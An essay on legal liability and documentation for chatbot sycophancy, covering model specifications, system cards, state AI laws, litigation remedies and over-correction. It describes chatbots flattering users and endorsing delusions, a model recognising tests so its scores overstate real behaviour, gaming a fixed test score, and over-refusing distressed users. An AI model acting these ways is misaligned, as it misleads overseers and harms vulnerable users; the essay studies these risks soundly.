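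Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model, Claude, relies more on describing a character than on listing rules. Anthropic writes that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their reliance on it, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. These sentences explain the aim well but give no test for when reliance becomes excessive. That makes it harder to prove that Claude broke the rule, and harder for Anthropic to prove that Claude followed it. Anthropic's system cards fill part of this gap, as they have reported test results for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions.

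Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is mainly about keeping models under human control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability and task completion, and requires models to accept shutdown. Those rules are fairly easy to test, but they do little to protect users from a model that flatters them. Microsoft plans to use a revised version from 2027, so the draft cannot serve as a standard for any model in the current lawsuits.

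System cards should connect these rules to test results, but often do so only partly. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan gives the example of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex, which covers whether the model avoids destroying data but does not clearly cover whether it pauses for approval when it should. Chan recommends that developers report a test for every behaviour in the specification or explain why they have none. If a company followed that advice, unexplained gaps would be easier to notice, which would help both users and plaintiffs' lawyers.

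Good test scores may also become less convincing as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves with users, so a lab should compare them with a sample of real conversations.

### Do lawsuits make labs write less?

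Companies sometimes warn that liability will discourage candour, and the worry is reasonable. Chan thinks that pressure to show compliance could lead developers to make their specifications vaguer or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve, though he treats the effect of liability as an open question. Plaintiffs already use companies' internal work against them. When Tech Justice Law announced Michael Lines's suit, for example, it alleged that OpenAI had ignored its own research.

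OpenAI's public documents suggest the opposite effect so far. After the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI extended its root rule on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. That December, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. In March 2026, when GPT-4o was the subject of more than a dozen lawsuits, OpenAI published the compliance scores, in which that model came last. The suits may have prompted some of this work. But published documents cannot show whether employees have stopped putting their doubts in writing.

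The best evidence for the worry comes from social media. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, Yvonne Williams, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. She held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the messages containing this advice. Meta denied wrongdoing. The ruling suggests that lawyers sometimes shape safety research, and that a company that uses them to hide results may create evidence more damaging than the results themselves.

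Legal review can be legitimate, since lawyers can make a rule clearer. OpenAI lists legal staff among the people who comment on the Spec. The sensible arrangement is for researchers to run and record release tests as usual, and to ask lawyers about liability separately. Labs will probably write more careful public documents and more guarded internal messages, but no study appears to have measured either effect.

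### A record for one release

A lab that wants a defensible record of sycophancy can take some steps directly from rulings, but has to work out others for itself.

| Practice | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Test foreseeable uses as well as intended ones | Ruling in *Barker* |
| Record the alternatives and their drawbacks | Follows from *Barker*, which makes the company justify its design |
| Investigate users' complaints with further tests | Follows from *West* |
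| After a failed test, change the design and test again | Car industry practice described in *Grimshaw*; an inference for AI |
| Test long conversations | Inference from how the alleged injuries happened |
| Set a numerical limit before testing | Inference; no court has set or required one |
| Record who approved the launch and why | Inference from the importance of managers' knowledge in *Grimshaw* |

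A lab that is about to replace the model behind its chatbot should begin its record with a definition that graders can apply. The lab could use Li and colleagues' rule, which counts agreement only if it makes a reply less honest or careful. The definition should include examples of warm replies that don't count, and staff should agree on it before they see any results.

Next, the lab lists the people it can expect to use the chatbot, including users it would rather not have. The list might include teenagers who lie about their age, people who have barely slept for days, lonely people who treat the chatbot as a partner, and novelists who want it to play a role. For each group, the lab records how sycophancy could affect them and which test covers that effect.

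The lab then tests short questions and conversations of 200 messages, running 400 trials of each on every version. Another model plays the user, and clinicians check a sample for realism. Before testing, the lab sets a maximum rate of 8 per cent for each kind of failure, after allowing for sampling error. All the numbers are invented.

| Failure | Current model | Candidate | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
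| Agrees with a false claim in a short question | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Endorses a false belief by the end of a long conversation | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| Disputes a true but surprising belief | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Gives a distressed user no support | 4% | 3% | 4% |

If the lab had tested only short questions, the candidate would have looked like an improvement. In long conversations it fails 15 per cent of the time, well above the ceiling. The difference from the current model's 12 per cent could be chance, and the lab should note that in the record. The lab reduces the weight of user approval in training and tests again. The revised candidate fails 5 per cent of the long conversations, or about 7 per cent at the upper end of the margin of error, so it passes. It may also dispute true beliefs slightly more often, and the lab should record that drawback.

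The written launch decision can then be short. It explains why the lab chose the revised candidate, which users remain at risk, what other safeguards protect them, and how the lab answered each objection. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, and a written reply might have shown whether anyone took those doubts seriously.

This record would be good evidence against negligence and very good evidence against punitive damages. It would not defeat every claim, because someone injured by the revised model could still argue that 5 per cent was too high. If managers had instead launched the first candidate because people spent longer with it, the same table would show a failed test, a feasible remedy and a commercial reason for ignoring it, much like the evidence in *Grimshaw*.

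After the launch, the lab needs a way to notice what its tests missed. It could decide in advance what result would make it restore the old model, then give the new model to 5 per cent of users for a week and compare their conversations with everyone else's. Very long conversations are rare, but if a company has 100 million users, 5 per cent is 5 million people, and if one in 1,000 of them has such a conversation that week, the lab would have 5,000 to study.

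When someone reports harm, the lab should record who saw the report, when, and what they did. Chan suggests that developers publish an account of each serious breach of a specification, covering its severity, the investigation, the remedy and any change to their procedures. The lab should also save the exact version of the chatbot involved, so that experts can rerun the conversation.

### What the statutes require

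The new state laws on frontier AI require some documentation, but very little of it concerns model character. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A user's suicide would not normally qualify, and 60 suicides in separate conversations would not either, because they would not be a single incident.

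New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who checks a framework for catastrophic risks may not look at sycophancy.

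California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is closer to the subject of these lawsuits. It requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users and to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods. It has no rule against flattery. A company that complies with all these laws can still lose a tort case, because courts generally treat safety statutes as a minimum.

European rules address model character somewhat more directly. Chan explains that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their specifications to the EU's AI Office. They may also have to document whether their models follow the parts of those specifications that relate to a systemic risk such as harmful manipulation. A regulator could plausibly treat severe sycophancy as relevant to manipulation, but the code does not settle that.

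### Changes that plaintiffs want

Some plaintiffs want courts to order changes as well as award money. The Raines' original complaint asked for age verification, parental controls, refusals that users cannot bypass, automatic endings to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, offer a much longer list for judges and lawyers. They reviewed nearly 100 earlier settlements and court orders in fields including tobacco, e-cigarettes and data privacy. Several of them work for Tech Justice Law, so the list partly shows what its clients may request in a settlement.

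The remedies Chapman and colleagues propose would prohibit chatbot replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation. They would also prohibit designs that increase sycophancy, even if the company's training produced it by accident. Minors would get a version without human-like features by default, and the company might also have to limit how its chatbot stores and uses memories across conversations. Chapman and colleagues prefer safe defaults to optional controls because few people change their settings. For similar reasons, they reject remedies that depend mainly on users' consent. They do not generally recommend staff training, which has not been shown to improve design.

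Their governance proposals would affect a lab's records most. A senior compliance officer would oversee the changes, and the company would have to align its product goals and employees' pay with them. An independent monitor would audit the results, and a public archive would hold documents from the litigation. The pay rule may be the most useful, since a team that earns bonuses for engagement has a reason to tolerate flattery even if the model's specification forbids it.

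They also recommend universal holdout experiments, in which a company withholds new features from a random group of users and compares that group with everyone else. This could produce evidence about causation that nobody has now. If 20 in 100,000 users had a psychiatric crisis each year, a million users would have about 200 crises, enough to detect a 50 per cent increase in an equally large group using a more sycophantic version. The company would still need a reliable way to count crises that happen outside the chat. It would also have to end the experiment if one version proved more dangerous.

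A ban on sycophancy would be hard to enforce. A court order has to be specific enough for the company to know what it forbids, and "do not flatter users" probably is not. A limit on one test score would be clear, but the company could train its model to pass that test. Having the monitor choose new tests each time would be better. An order to change what a model writes would also face a stronger First Amendment objection than an order to verify ages or switch off memory.

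Settlements avoid some of these problems because the company agrees to the terms. Meta's settlement with the states is the closest model, but there are no details yet on how Meta will carry out its promises or how anyone will judge them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* recommends that independent oversight focus on whether the settlement measurably reduces risks to young people. That would be a good standard for chatbots too, since a company can install every required feature without making anyone safer.

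### The risk of over-correction

A lab that fears lawsuits may train its model to refuse too much, or to give people in distress little more than a phone number. OpenAI treats some of this as a fault in its October 2025 Spec. Its examples of bad replies to a suicidal user include changing the subject, and giving a hotline along with a statement that the chatbot is not a therapist. If a user writes that he wants to shoot someone, OpenAI counts a bare refusal as a minor fault, and the approved reply encourages him to talk to someone he trusts. A plaintiff could therefore cite the Spec against a model that responds coldly to users as well as one that flatters them.

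But such a plaintiff would have a much harder case. Under *Nally*, the case about church counsellors, a company can argue that it had no duty to help. The jury would see a transcript of a conversation that ended early, with no shocking reply in it. Tort law therefore gives companies a stronger reason to avoid harmful replies than useless ones, although both can hurt people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people a month tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and 50 of them get a dangerously bad reply. Ending every such conversation would prevent those 50 replies but turn away the other 99,950 people. If talking would have led even one in 500 of those people to seek help they otherwise wouldn't have, ending the conversations would deprive about 200 people of that help. It would be much better to find and fix the 50 bad replies. The Raines' request for automatic endings has this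 weakness, while firm refusals to discuss suicide methods deprive users of very little.

The risk-benefit test partly corrects the imbalance, because jurors must consider a safer design's drawbacks for users, but a company can rely on this only if it has measured those drawbacks. The invented record therefore counts unsupported users and wrongly disputed beliefs as well as sycophantic replies. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a reason to take lack of support seriously, since people with the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse after saying goodbye to it.

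A company can also write separate principles for teenagers, which let it be stricter with them without making the chatbot colder for every adult, provided it can tell who is a teenager. It should still introduce any large change in character gradually, because someone who depends on a warm chatbot may experience a sudden change as a rejection. Some GPT-4o users protested when OpenAI withdrew the model without notice in August 2025. A lab that plans to make a model more reserved should test the change on people who already use the old one heavily, because tests with new users would miss this harm.
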